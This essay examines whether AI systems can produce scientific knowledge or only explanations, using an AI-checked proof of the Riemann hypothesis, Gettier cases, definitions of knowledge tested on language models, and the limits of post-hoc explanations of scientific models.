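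The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library announced that independent checkers had accepted the proof, and that it proved the hypothesis as already stated in the library. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people trust these checks because programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

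If reliabilism is right, mathematicians could then know that the Riemann hypothesis was true, even though no one could yet explain the full proof. The checks also weaken Heidari and Mohseni's argument that, until people can independently confirm that AI systems are reliable, only humans who understand the work can provide the necessary check. The people checking this proof had to understand the statement being proved and trust the kernel, but they did not have to understand the proof's argument.

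A readable proof can be much less secure. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

Efforts to explain Alpöge's proof began at once. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines and another of about 300,000 lines that was meant to be easier to read. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that shorter code is not necessarily easy to understand. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the main argument in fifteen steps, and others produced accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, AI wrote much of the two long accounts,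 and no independent person had fully reviewed them by the end of November.

Mathematicians can already explain part of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two steps of a familiar kind. The estimate bounds certain sums over the primes up to *x* by only slightly more than *x*^(1/2), across long ranges of *x*. A zero with real part *β* greater than 1/2 would make these sums oscillate with a size of roughly *x*^*β*. At *x* = 10¹², for example, a zero with *β* = 3/4 would produce oscillations of about 10⁹, while the bound would be not far above 10⁶. So no zero can have a real part greater than 1/2. The zeros are symmetric about 1/2, so none can have a smaller real part either, apart from the known exceptions.

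A number theorist could explain these last two steps to a student and defend them against questions. Most of the difficulty is in the estimate, which draws on a great deal of modern number theory. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. It does not derive one arithmetic bound, so readers can see how the hypothesis would follow from that bound but have to look elsewhere for a reason to believe the bound.

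## Whether it matters that knowledge has no complete definition

Doshi-Velez and Kim treat the lack of a complete definition of knowledge as a reason to ask for explanations instead. Sixty years of work in epistemology support their premise that no complete definition exists, but it is doubtful that their conclusion follows. Mathematicians can argue about whether a checked proof lets them know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, though none of them could completely define knowledge.

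### Justified true belief

The best-known attempt to define knowledge is *justified true belief*. On this account, a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The justification requirement excludes lucky guesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea that philosophers once widely accepted this account is a convenient fiction, since its critics did the most to spell it out. But Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer both defended versions of it in the 1950s.

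Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that someone can have a justified true belief without having knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that she is also justified in believing anything she correctly deduces from a justified belief.

In his first example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith doesn't realise it, but he will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it. But he doesn't know it, because the coins that make it true are his own, which he never counted.

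### Two repairs and the cases against them

Smith inferred his conclusion from a falsehood, that Jones would get the job. Some philosophers therefore added a fourth condition, that the person must not have inferred her belief from anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which James, sitting on a park bench, sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a robot, so lifelike that nobody could tell by looking, and James doesn't know that such robots exist. A real dog is a few feet away, hidden from him. James is right that there is a dog in the field, and he is justified in trusting his eyes. He simply looked and inferred nothing, so his belief meets the new condition, yet he doesn't know that there is a dog there.

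In 1981 Robert Nozick defended a different condition, called *sensitivity*, which requires that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. James's belief fails this condition, because he would have believed there was a dog even if the real one had been elsewhere. Saul Kripke constructed a problem case for sensitivity by adding colours to the county of barn façades. Suppose all the façades are green and all the real barns are red, and Henry, who doesn't know this, is looking at a real barn. If there had been no red barn in that spot, he would not have believed he was seeing a red barn, so this belief is sensitive. But he might have seen a green façade there and taken it for a barn, so his belief that he is seeing a barn is not sensitive. Under Nozick's condition, Henry could therefore know that he is seeing a red barn but not that he is seeing a barn, although intuitively he knows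 neither.

### A recipe for counterexamples

Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that such repairs will keep failing. Her argument applies to any definition of knowledge as true belief plus some further condition, as long as a belief can meet that condition and still be false. She gives a recipe for a counterexample:

1. Describe someone whose belief meets the further condition but is false through bad luck.
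2. Add a stroke of good luck that makes the belief true, and leave her grounds for it exactly as they were.

One of her examples is Dr Jones, whose patient has every symptom of virus X and a very high level of antibodies against it. No other known virus causes these symptoms, so Dr Jones concludes that the patient has virus X. All her evidence is true, and she has no access to strong evidence against the diagnosis. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the patient's odd biochemistry has kept his antibodies high since an old infection. Suppose he has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to affect his symptoms or antibodies. The diagnosis is then true, but Dr Jones doesn't know it, because the new infection has nothing to do with her evidence.

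Zagzebski allows some ways to avoid the problem. Philosophers can define justification so strictly that nobody is ever justified in believing a falsehood, but then Dr Jones's excellent evidence would not have justified her original diagnosis. They can also loosen the link between justification and truth so much that a little more luck does no harm, and accept that Smith knows about the coins. Or they can exclude luck explicitly, by roughly defining knowledge as well-founded belief that is not true by luck. The recipe doesn't work against that definition, but the definition is vague, because some luck is harmless. For example, someone who learns facts from an encyclopedia she won in a raffle knows them, even though she was lucky to learn them.

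### Knowledge without an analysis

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson drew the more radical conclusion that knowledge can't be analyzed into simpler parts, and that philosophers should use it to explain other things, such as evidence. On his view, a person's evidence is everything she knows. Williamson recalls a professor in New Mexico who exclaimed in 1994 that he would give up philosophy if he thought this idea was right.

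Williamson still accepts that people can know only truths, and that a belief must be safe to count as knowledge. But he warns that we may have to decide whether someone knows something before we can decide whether her belief is safe. That is awkward for Khalifa, who uses safety to define scientific knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no very straightforward argument for Williamson's position, and the case for it is mostly that philosophers can explain a lot by starting from knowledge. If he is right, Doshi-Velez and Kim's premise is true, but scientists need not worry about the lack of a definition.

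### What the premise has to mean

Doshi-Velez and Kim write that nobody can completely state what knowledge is. They could mean that philosophers have no correct analysis of the concept, which Gettier and Zagzebski give good reasons to believe. Or they could mean that a scientist cannot specify in advance what she wants to learn, in a form that a computer could optimise or a test could score.

Their wording suggests the claim about the concept, and so does the neighbouring entry on ethics, where the trouble is partly that fairness is too abstract to encode. But their general thesis is about how people formalise problems, and their other examples mostly involve ordinary concepts. In one, an automotive engineer studies engine data to build a better car rather than to predict engine failures. She knows what a car is, but she can't write a formula for everything that would make one better. Similarly,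 engineers can't test a complex system completely because it has too many possible inputs, and a better definition of safety would not reduce the number of inputs.

The oceanographer couldn't train a network to produce knowledge about the sea even if someone solved Gettier's problem tomorrow. Perhaps everyone would come to agree with Ernest Sosa that knowledge is *apt* belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's skill. He compares it to an archer's shot that hits the target because she aimed well, not because one gust of wind blew the arrow off course and another blew it back. To score a belief as apt, the oceanographer would have to know whether it was true, which is what she wants to find out. The definition also applies as much to the number of pebbles on the beach as to the cause of the tides, so it gives no basis for choosing which to investigate.

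AlphaFold's developers did not need a complete definition of knowledge. What matters is how fully researchers can specify and check the answer they want. A mathematician can specify and check the answer fully when she wants a proof of a stated theorem, only partly when she wants to know why the theorem holds, and hardly at all when she wants an interesting new theorem.

The argument would therefore be stronger if it started from the difficulty of specifying what one wants to learn, as Zachary Lipton's version did in 2016. But it would then cover less of science, because researchers can specify many of their questions very well.

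Gettier's problem still has some practical value because it draws attention to a particular kind of error. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes an engineering version of it in software agents, which combine a language model with other tools. Common designs don't clearly separate what a tool has observed from what a model has generated, so a statement can pass for knowledge even though its supposed justification has no connection to the facts that make it true. Engineers can look for this fault without settling how to define knowledge.

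### Five definitions for language models

An imperfect definition might still be good enough for a test. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) worked out what five definitions from epistemology would each require of a language model. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, to rate their agreement with each definition from 1 to 5. The table counts 4 and 5 as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

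| Knowledge is | What a language model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief that fits with one's other beliefs | Confidence in a truth and in all that follows from it, and no belief that conflicts with it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | Confidence in a truth, and a rationale for it | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| A basic state with no analysis | The statement in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
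| Belief that comes from intellectual virtue | Confidence in a truth, caused only by aiming at truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | Probable belief in a truth and in its relevant consequences | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. They concluded that its beliefs conflict, so it fails the first definition in the table. But it gave a sound step-by-step explanation of why platypuses are mammals, so it meets the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. It also meets the definition based on predictions, because most mammals don't lay eggs.

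The conflict may not be real. When people say that mammals don't lay eggs, they allow for exceptions, much as they do when they say that birds fly. The first definition is also too strict for human beings, since it would require anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them.

Some of the paper's attributions to philosophers are doubtful too. Fierro and colleagues credit justified true belief to Nozick, although the versions Gettier criticized were Chisholm's and Ayer's. They also say Williamson holds that truth is relative to the person who knows, but his view is that people can know only what is true, so the 84 per cent of philosophers who disagreed with the third definition may not have been rejecting his view.

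More important for science, all the definitions except the one with the knowledge bank require the tester to know which statements are true. Researchers usually take true statements from a database of established facts. This works for facts about platypuses, but a scientist who wants to learn something new has no such database.

Work since 2024 has made progress on narrower questions. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats a model's belief as a probability and tests how it responds to evidence. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after evidence *E* is

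*P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)*

Irrelevant evidence should not change the probability of *H*, because *P(E | H)* equals *P(E)*. But the models became less confident and less accurate when they received it.

Other researchers have tested whether models can separate what a person believes from what is true. Suzgun and colleagues introduced a benchmark for this in 2025 and found that models often fail to acknowledge a user's stated belief when it is false. For example, a model might correct the user when asked only what she believes. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) adds, as its title indicates, that the wording of the question matters.

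Two papers on language models proceed without a complete definition of knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can have *tacit knowledge* in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which depends on the causal structure behind their answers. *The Polite Liar* (2025) asks only whether models have grounds for what they assert, and sets aside whether they know anything. If a model states that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday without access to tracking data, its assertion is unjustified, whatever we think about machine knowledge.

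### Looking for what one cannot define

Plato's *Meno* contains an argument that nobody can search for something without knowing what it is. Socrates admits that he doesn't know what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how he will do that, and how he would recognise virtue if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma: nobody can inquire into what he already knows, because he has no need to, or into what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for.

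Socrates replies with a demonstration. He asks an uneducated slave boy for a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long, which means eight square feet. The boy suggests sides of four feet, which make sixteen square feet, and then three feet, which make nine. Socrates's questions lead him to see that the new square should stand on the diagonal of the old one. The diagonal divides the old square into two triangles of two square feet each, and the new square contains four such triangles. No whole number or fraction gives the length of the new square's side, so the boy could not have stated the answer beforehand in numbers he knew, but he could count well enough to reject the wrong squares and recognise the right one.

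In 1966, Peter Geach criticised Socrates for assuming, in dialogues such as the *Euthyphro*, that people who can't define a term don't know when they are applying it correctly. He pointed out that we know many things without being able to define the words we use to express them, and that examples can teach us what a word means. Sailors could tell when the tide had turned long before anyone could define a tide. If Geach is right, a scientist can look for knowledge, and often tell when she has found it, without being able to define it.

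The dilemma is harder to dismiss when nobody has asked the question yet. If the tide network has learned an effect that no oceanographer suspects, nobody will have written a test for it. An explanation of the network might show someone the effect, and she could then judge it much as the boy judged his squares. This is probably the best reason to ask for explanations, and it doesn't depend on how philosophers define knowledge.

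Later in the *Meno*, Socrates suggests that true opinions become knowledge when someone ties them down by working out the reason why. Gettier cites this passage as one where Plato may accept something like justified true belief. That view would suit Doshi-Velez and Kim well, because explanations would turn true belief into knowledge. But in the *Theaetetus*, Socrates considers whether knowledge is true judgement with an account, tries three meanings of "account", and finds that none works.

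### Explanation has no agreed definition either

A critic can object that the 2017 argument also applies to explanation, since Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that they have no formal definition of it. If scientists can ask for explanations without one, the lack of a complete definition of knowledge gives them no reason to stop aiming at knowledge.

The search for a definition of explanation has gone much like the search for a definition of knowledge. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that an argument explains a fact if it meets these conditions:

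- The statement of the fact follows logically from the premises.
- The premises include a general law, and the deduction would fail without it.
- Observation or experiment could in principle test the premises.
- The premises are true.

The standard counterexample, which philosophers usually credit to Sylvain Bromberger, involves a flagpole. When the sun is at an angle *θ* above the horizon, a pole of height *h* casts a shadow of length

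*s = h / tan θ*

When the sun is at 30 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a shadow 10/0.577, or about 17.3, metres long. We can deduce this from the pole's height, the sun's position and the law that light travels in straight lines, and the deduction explains why the shadow is that long. But the same equation gives *h = s* tan *θ*, so we can also deduce from the shadow, the sun's position and the same law that the pole is ten metres high. This deduction meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres high. The oceanographer would make the same mistake if she deduced from her gauge readings that the moon was new, and then gave the high water as the reason it was new.

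An obvious repair is to require the premises to state the cause, but philosophers have no agreed definition of causation. Some explanations also don't seem to mention causes. For example, a mother can't share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by three.

Most people can see without a definition that the shadow doesn't explain the flagpole and that Smith doesn't know about the coins, so explanation has no advantage over knowledge here.

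### Testing one explanation at a time

The best reply is that explanations are easier to work with. A machine can't print out knowledge, which is a state of a person, but it can print out an explanation. The oceanographer can read it, ask about a step she finds unclear, and derive a prediction to check. If the explanation fails, she can discard it and ask for another. She has to judge only the explanation in front of her, and experimenters can measure whether it helps people. This is a good practical reason for scientists to ask for explanations, and it doesn't depend on knowledge lacking a complete definition.

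The reply has a limit, because an explanation can pass a test without being correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that once researchers have formalised a stand-in for the quality of explanations, the remaining task is "squarely an optimization problem". Their entry on mismatched objectives describes the danger of optimising a stand-in. If the oceanographer trained a program to produce explanations that she rated highly, it would learn to match her preferences, which might favour some false explanations.

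Testing what a system does is not enough either. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes cases in which a model took the correct action but explained it incorrectly, and compares them to Gettier cases. A tester who scored only the actions would have missed the faulty explanations.

Even if a program has not been trained to pass the test, most of the explanations that pass can be false. Suppose the program offers the oceanographer 1,000 explanations, of which 50 are correct, and her test passes 90 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the incorrect ones. Then 45 correct and 95 incorrect explanations pass, so an explanation that passes has only a 32 per cent chance of being correct.

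A second test with the same pass rates would leave about 40 correct explanations and 10 incorrect ones, which raises the chance that a remaining explanation is correct to about 80 per cent. But this works only if the two tests don't tend to pass the same incorrect explanations. If her first test was whether an explanation sounded plausible to her, she would gain much more by checking it against gauges in other harbours than by asking a colleague whether it sounded plausible to him.

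## Whether an explanation of a model explains the world

In the 1990s, researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. According to one of the resulting rules, patients with asthma had a lower risk. More of them survived because doctors thought they were at high risk, admitted them immediately and treated them aggressively, not because asthma protected them. Kim and Doshi-Velez used the case in their tutorial to show how an explanation can expose a danger.

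In an example with invented figures, pneumonia under ordinary care kills 10 per cent of patients without asthma and 20 per cent of patients with it. Aggressive treatment cuts the death rate for asthmatic patients to 5 per cent. If a hospital treats every asthmatic patient aggressively, 5 per cent of them will die, compared with 10 per cent of the other patients. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict both rates correctly, and the rule "asthma halves the risk" will faithfully explain the model. But if the hospital responds to the low predicted risk by returning asthmatic patients to ordinary care, 20 per cent of them will die.

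Doctors could tell the rule was wrong about the disease because they already knew asthma was dangerous. A scientist studying an illness that nobody understands might mistake a similar rule for a discovery and start looking for how asthma protects the lungs.

### The phenomenon, the model and the explanation

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, ask whether a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are together enough to justify a claim about how the world works. They distinguish three things:

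- *f* is the phenomenon, which they treat as a function from circumstances to outcomes.
- *h* is the model, which approximates *f*.
- *g* is the explanation, which describes *h*.

They write the chain as *f* ← *h* ← *g*, where *f* is the real-world process, *h* is the model, *g* is the explanation, and each arrow points at the thing approximated. To check reliability, a scientist compares the outputs of *h* with the outcomes of *f*. To check faithfulness, she compares *g* with *h*. But she wants to know the structure of *f*, meaning its causes, its mechanism, and what would happen if things were different. Neither check tests for that, which is why the asthma rule can pass both.

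Oh and Jin discuss a 2021 study in which Alex DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the lungs, but also on the edges of the image and on the markers that show radiologists which side is left. The maps were right about this. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, where that link no longer held, the networks lost about half their performance.

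The maps did not distinguish a marker from a diseased lung. Someone had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for to tell which was related to COVID-19.

### A cause and its stand-in

Testing at new hospitals exposed the markers, but it can't expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease at every hospital. Oh and Jin suggest that the way staff position a patient for an X-ray might be such a feature. More data would not help, as a simpler example shows.

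Suppose that a dam upstream of the harbour has a gate. Whenever the gate is open, the water in the harbour rises by 30 centimetres and a warning lamp on the dam comes on. The oceanographer has records for 100 days. The gate was open and the lamp lit on 40 of them, and the gate was closed and the lamp dark on the other 60. Let *C* be 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed, and let *L* be 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark. The extra height of the water is

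*f = 30C*

but a network that computes

*h = aC + (30 − a)L*

gets all 100 days right whatever the value of *a*. If *a* is 30, the network relies only on the gate. If *a* is 0, it relies only on the lamp. Another thousand days of records would not narrow down *a*, as long as the lamp kept working.

A faithful explanation gives the value of *a* in the oceanographer's particular network. To find out what raises the water, she has to test the gate and the lamp separately. She could ask the dam's operators to open the gate with the bulb removed, and then switch on the lamp with the gate closed.

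| Gate and lamp | Actual rise (cm) | Network using the gate (*a* = 30) | Network using both (*a* = 15) | Network using the lamp (*a* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate open, lamp lit | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Gate closed, lamp dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate open, bulb removed | 30 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Gate closed, lamp switched on by hand | 0 | 0 | 15 | 30 |

The first two rows cover all her records, and the networks give the same forecasts for them. The last two rows show the results of her interventions. Opening the gate raises the water whether or not the lamp is lit, and the lamp has no effect. She has to intervene in the real harbour. If she only typed "gate closed, lamp lit" into the third network, it would forecast a rise of 30 centimetres, and she would learn about the network but nothing about the water.

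Sailors once suffered from a confusion of this kind. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, describe how the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cure scurvy, and how the British navy gave every sailor a daily ration from 1797. For more than a century afterwards, the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Suppliers had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper tubes, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Sailors were still getting citrus juice, but it didn't always contain enough vitamin C, the substance that cures scurvy, which chemists identified only in the 1930s. People could then explain the failures and manufacture the vitamin cheaply.

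### Perfect predictions by another method

A model could avoid every misleading feature, match the phenomenon on every possible input, and still work differently from it. Imagine a flat, triangular crystal that grows one row at a time, with each new row one atom longer than the last. One program finds the number of atoms after *n* rows by adding 1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to *n*. Another computes

*n(n + 1) / 2*

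Both programs give the right answer for any number of rows, such as 5,050 for 100 rows. A faithful explanation of the first program also describes how the crystal grows, but a faithful explanation of the second describes a multiplication and a halving, neither of which corresponds to anything in the crystal.

Suppose a scientist has the first program and believes that the crystal grows the way the program adds. She is right, but if she had been using the second program, its reliability and faithfulness would have supported a false belief equally well. Oh and Jin conclude that she is right only by luck, so she doesn't know how the crystal grows. She could find out by counting the atoms halfway through. After 50 rows there are 1,275, a number that the first program reaches on its way to 5,050 but the second never does. That count would be new evidence about the crystal, which neither program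 could supply.

Researchers might try to avoid the problem by building the right structure into the model before training it. Oh and Jin reply that the researchers would then supply the claim about the world themselves. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* gives an example. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network so that its connections stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". He still considers it a significant achievement, and the researchers did recover how the force depends on distance, which they had not built in.

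### Whether success is evidence of the right structure

Oh and Jin's argument from luck relies on the strong principle that someone's credentials can't justify a true belief if they would be equally good were the belief false. Taken literally, this would rule out a lot of ordinary evidence. For example, a patient's symptoms can justify a diagnosis even though another disease could occasionally cause the same symptoms.

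A model's success is good evidence that it has the right structure only if models without that structure rarely succeed. Likewise, passing the oceanographer's test of 1,000 explanations is good evidence for an explanation only if wrong ones rarely pass.

Beisbart considers a similar argument, that a network which succeeded over an extremely broad range of cases would plausibly be tracking real laws or causes. He doesn't object to this in principle, but thinks present networks usually have such a narrow range that they could succeed just by picking up correlations. So Oh and Jin are right that a scientist needs information from outside the chain, but she might not need a theory of the particular phenomenon. It could be enough to know how networks of that type usually succeed.

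### A network that predicted orbits

For the 2025 study *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting stars according to Newton's laws and produced about ten million sequences of positions. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used for language models, with about 109 million adjustable settings to predict where the planets would go next. It very accurately predicted orbits that were not in its training data.

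Predicting orbits accurately doesn't require Newton's theory. Kepler described how planets move, including the shapes of their orbits and how their speed changes. Decades later, Newton explained this motion by a force that depends on the bodies' masses and the distance between them. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had gone from something like Kepler's description to something like Newton's explanation.

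They tested this by training the network a little further, on a small number of examples, to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. If the network had already organised its predictions around masses and distances, it should have learned the new task easily, because the force depends on them in a simple way, but it did badly. The researchers then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find a law that described the network's outputs. The search returned formulas that looked nothing like Newton's law, and different ones for different samples of solar systems. The same search did find Newton's law when they ran it on a predictor that worked from the true masses and positions, so the failure was not due to the search method.

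Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network relied on shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits but did not carry over to other tasks. Their evidence about what was inside the network is indirect, because it might have encoded masses and distances in a form that a little extra training could not exploit. The result also concerns one kind of network trained on orbits, so it doesn't settle what larger models trained on other data have learned. Still, this network's excellent predictions would clearly have been a poor reason to believe that it worked like the solar system. A physicist who read a faithful account of its shortcuts as laws of gravity would have been badly misled.

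### Link uncertainty

Emily Sullivan agrees that scientists need evidence from outside the model. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that understanding is limited mainly by *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to a phenomenon, and much less by the model's opacity. She thinks that with enough of this evidence, scientists can often understand the phenomenon without understanding much about the model.

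Her first example is a model of segregated neighbourhoods that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Anyone can run it with two kinds of coin on a chequerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although every coin would have stayed put where only 30 per cent of its neighbours were like it. The model shows that mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they did segregate any real city, which might be segregated entirely because of racist institutions. It took until the early 1990s for researchers to find some limited evidence that preferences like these influence where people actually live.

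This evidence reduced the link uncertainty without anyone having to learn more about the coins. Sullivan similarly argues that a climate scientist whose program computes 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 doesn't need to know the order in which the computer multiplies the numbers.

She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- The *melanoma* network classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting the appearance of a mole with cancer, so link uncertainty is low. Sullivan thinks that the network can help doctors understand why they should remove a particular mole for testing, although its training images showed mostly white skin.
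- *Deep patient* predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 78 medical problems, and it improved accuracy by 15 per cent. But it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. The developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about a patient. In Sullivan's view this suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, and link uncertainty is higher.
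- A third network tries to tell from photographs on dating websites whether people identify as gay or straight. Shown a gay and a straight person, with five pictures of each, it labelled them correctly 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones. Link uncertainty is vast.

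All three networks predict well, but on Sullivan's view a scientist can learn much more from the first than from the third. The networks are equally opaque, so the difference must come from what scientists already know about the subject.

### What the critics say about opacity

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that link uncertainty matters, but they think opacity matters too. A climate scientist can ignore how a program multiplies because she knows exactly what it is supposed to compute, but nobody has a comparable description of what a large neural network computes. They also argue that a scientist who doesn't know which features a network uses can't tell whether it succeeds for reasons related to the phenomenon.

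According to Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, they think Sullivan's claim is plausible only for *objectual understanding*, some grasp of a subject and how its parts are connected. Someone can have this without an explanation. For example, a doctor might learn from Deep Patient that certain entries in medical records often precede schizophrenia, and so understand the disease a little better without knowing why anyone develops it.

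Boge and Mosig use AlphaFold as a counterexample to Sullivan. Scientists have extensive, excellent evidence connecting its predictions to real proteins, so it is hard to see what link uncertainty remains. Yet AlphaFold doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does. Sullivan could answer that the evidence connects AlphaFold to the shapes of proteins but not to the process of folding. That seems fair, but it means that how much a model can teach depends on whether the evidence concerns the right question as well as on how much evidence there is.

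The case of the X-ray networks suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. DeGrave and colleagues made the networks less opaque and so discovered that the link between the networks and the disease was weak. A scientist who knows nothing about what a model relies on doesn't know which link to gather evidence for. In the harbour example, the oceanographer would be unlikely to think of removing the bulb if nobody had told her that the network was using the lamp.

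Unlike Räz and Beisbart, Boge and Mosig think a scientist needs to know what information the model has learned, but not how it works inside. Particle physicists have shown how to find out what a network has learned. They trained one to separate signals from background events, then added quantities calculated from physical laws to its training data. This hardly improved its performance. When they statistically removed the same information from the data, its performance collapsed. The network had evidently learned the information on its own, and the physicists found this out without examining its inner workings.

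Beisbart tries to reconcile the optimists and the sceptics by asking what it would take to understand, from a network alone, why something happened. A scientist would need an explanation that was at least largely correct, and she would have to accept it with good reason and be able to reason from it. He then writes out what a typical network offers as an argument:

1. The input describes the system correctly.
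2. The system's outcomes depend on such inputs in the way the network computes.
3. So the output describes the system correctly.

There might be a law or a mechanism behind Premise 2, or only correlations, and scientists typically don't know which. A conventional weather simulation is different because its builders put the equations of fluid motion into it. Beisbart concludes that training a network and using it successfully doesn't normally provide an explanation. But scientists can still use networks in a longer investigation to find information that helps explain something.

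### How things could be

This longer investigation usually starts with a *how-possibly explanation*, which describes how something could come about, while a *how-actually explanation* describes how it does. Schelling's chequerboard at first provided only a how-possibly explanation. Oh and Jin think that explanations of reliable models can provide candidate how-possibly explanations, but not how-actually ones.

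Even a candidate explanation needs some outside support, as they point out. We can't tell from a description of a network which of its features might matter in the world and which are accidents of its training data. "The network relies on the lamp" becomes a hypothesis about the harbour only when someone asks whether the lamp could affect the water, and anyone who knows what lamps do will reject it at once. "The network relies on the gate" remains a candidate because a gate can obviously let in water.

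Sullivan credits the deep patient network with explaining a little too much. She thinks it explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records. But that is a fact about prediction, and it wouldn't give a doctor even a possible explanation of how schizophrenia develops. She is more convincing when she adds that researchers can use the network to find correlations to investigate with clinical trials or long-term studies.

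A good candidate explanation can save a researcher a lot of work. If an outcome might depend on any two of forty measurements, there are 780 pairs to consider. An explanation that picks out one pair gives her a place to start, and she loses only a little time if it is wrong. This is a sensible reason to ask for explanations, even if she doesn't believe any of them beforehand.

Boge describes two ways that explaining a network can help scientists understand the phenomenon. They may discover how the network arrives at its predictions and adopt its method as a new approach to their subject. Or they may find out which variables it relies on and use them to build a separate, understandable model that makes the same predictions. Physicists have already done the second, for example by turning what a network had learned into a formula. Boge warns that they worked with data that was already well understood,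 and that doing the same with other data may be much harder.

Scientists can also experiment on the model itself. Beisbart describes a study by Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger of a machine-learning model of the earth's surface temperature. The model reproduced the warming that has occurred when they included the influence of human emissions, but not when they left it out. This supports the conclusion that human activity causes at least part of the warming, but only if the model represents the climate accurately enough. Climate scientists have many independent reasons to accept the conclusion. Without those reasons, the comparison would show only how the model behaves, like typing a new setting of the gate and lamp into the tide network.

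Boge and Mosig therefore want researchers to make explanations of models testable, like any other scientific explanation. An explanation that only identifies which region of an image mattered is hard to test. If it includes the claim that a certain kind of cell in that region is a sign of disease, a laboratory can check whether those cells are present. Some hypotheses obtained from models have later passed such tests.

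### What an attribution can leave out

A scientist has to be right about a model to get a useful candidate from it. Many scientists use *feature attribution*, which divides a model's output among its inputs according to how much each supposedly contributed. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim (who also co-wrote the 2017 argument) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that several popular methods can get these contributions wrong.

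Their theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is *linear* if, when one model is the sum of two others, each input's share in that model is the sum of its shares in the other two. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the best-known methods, have both properties.

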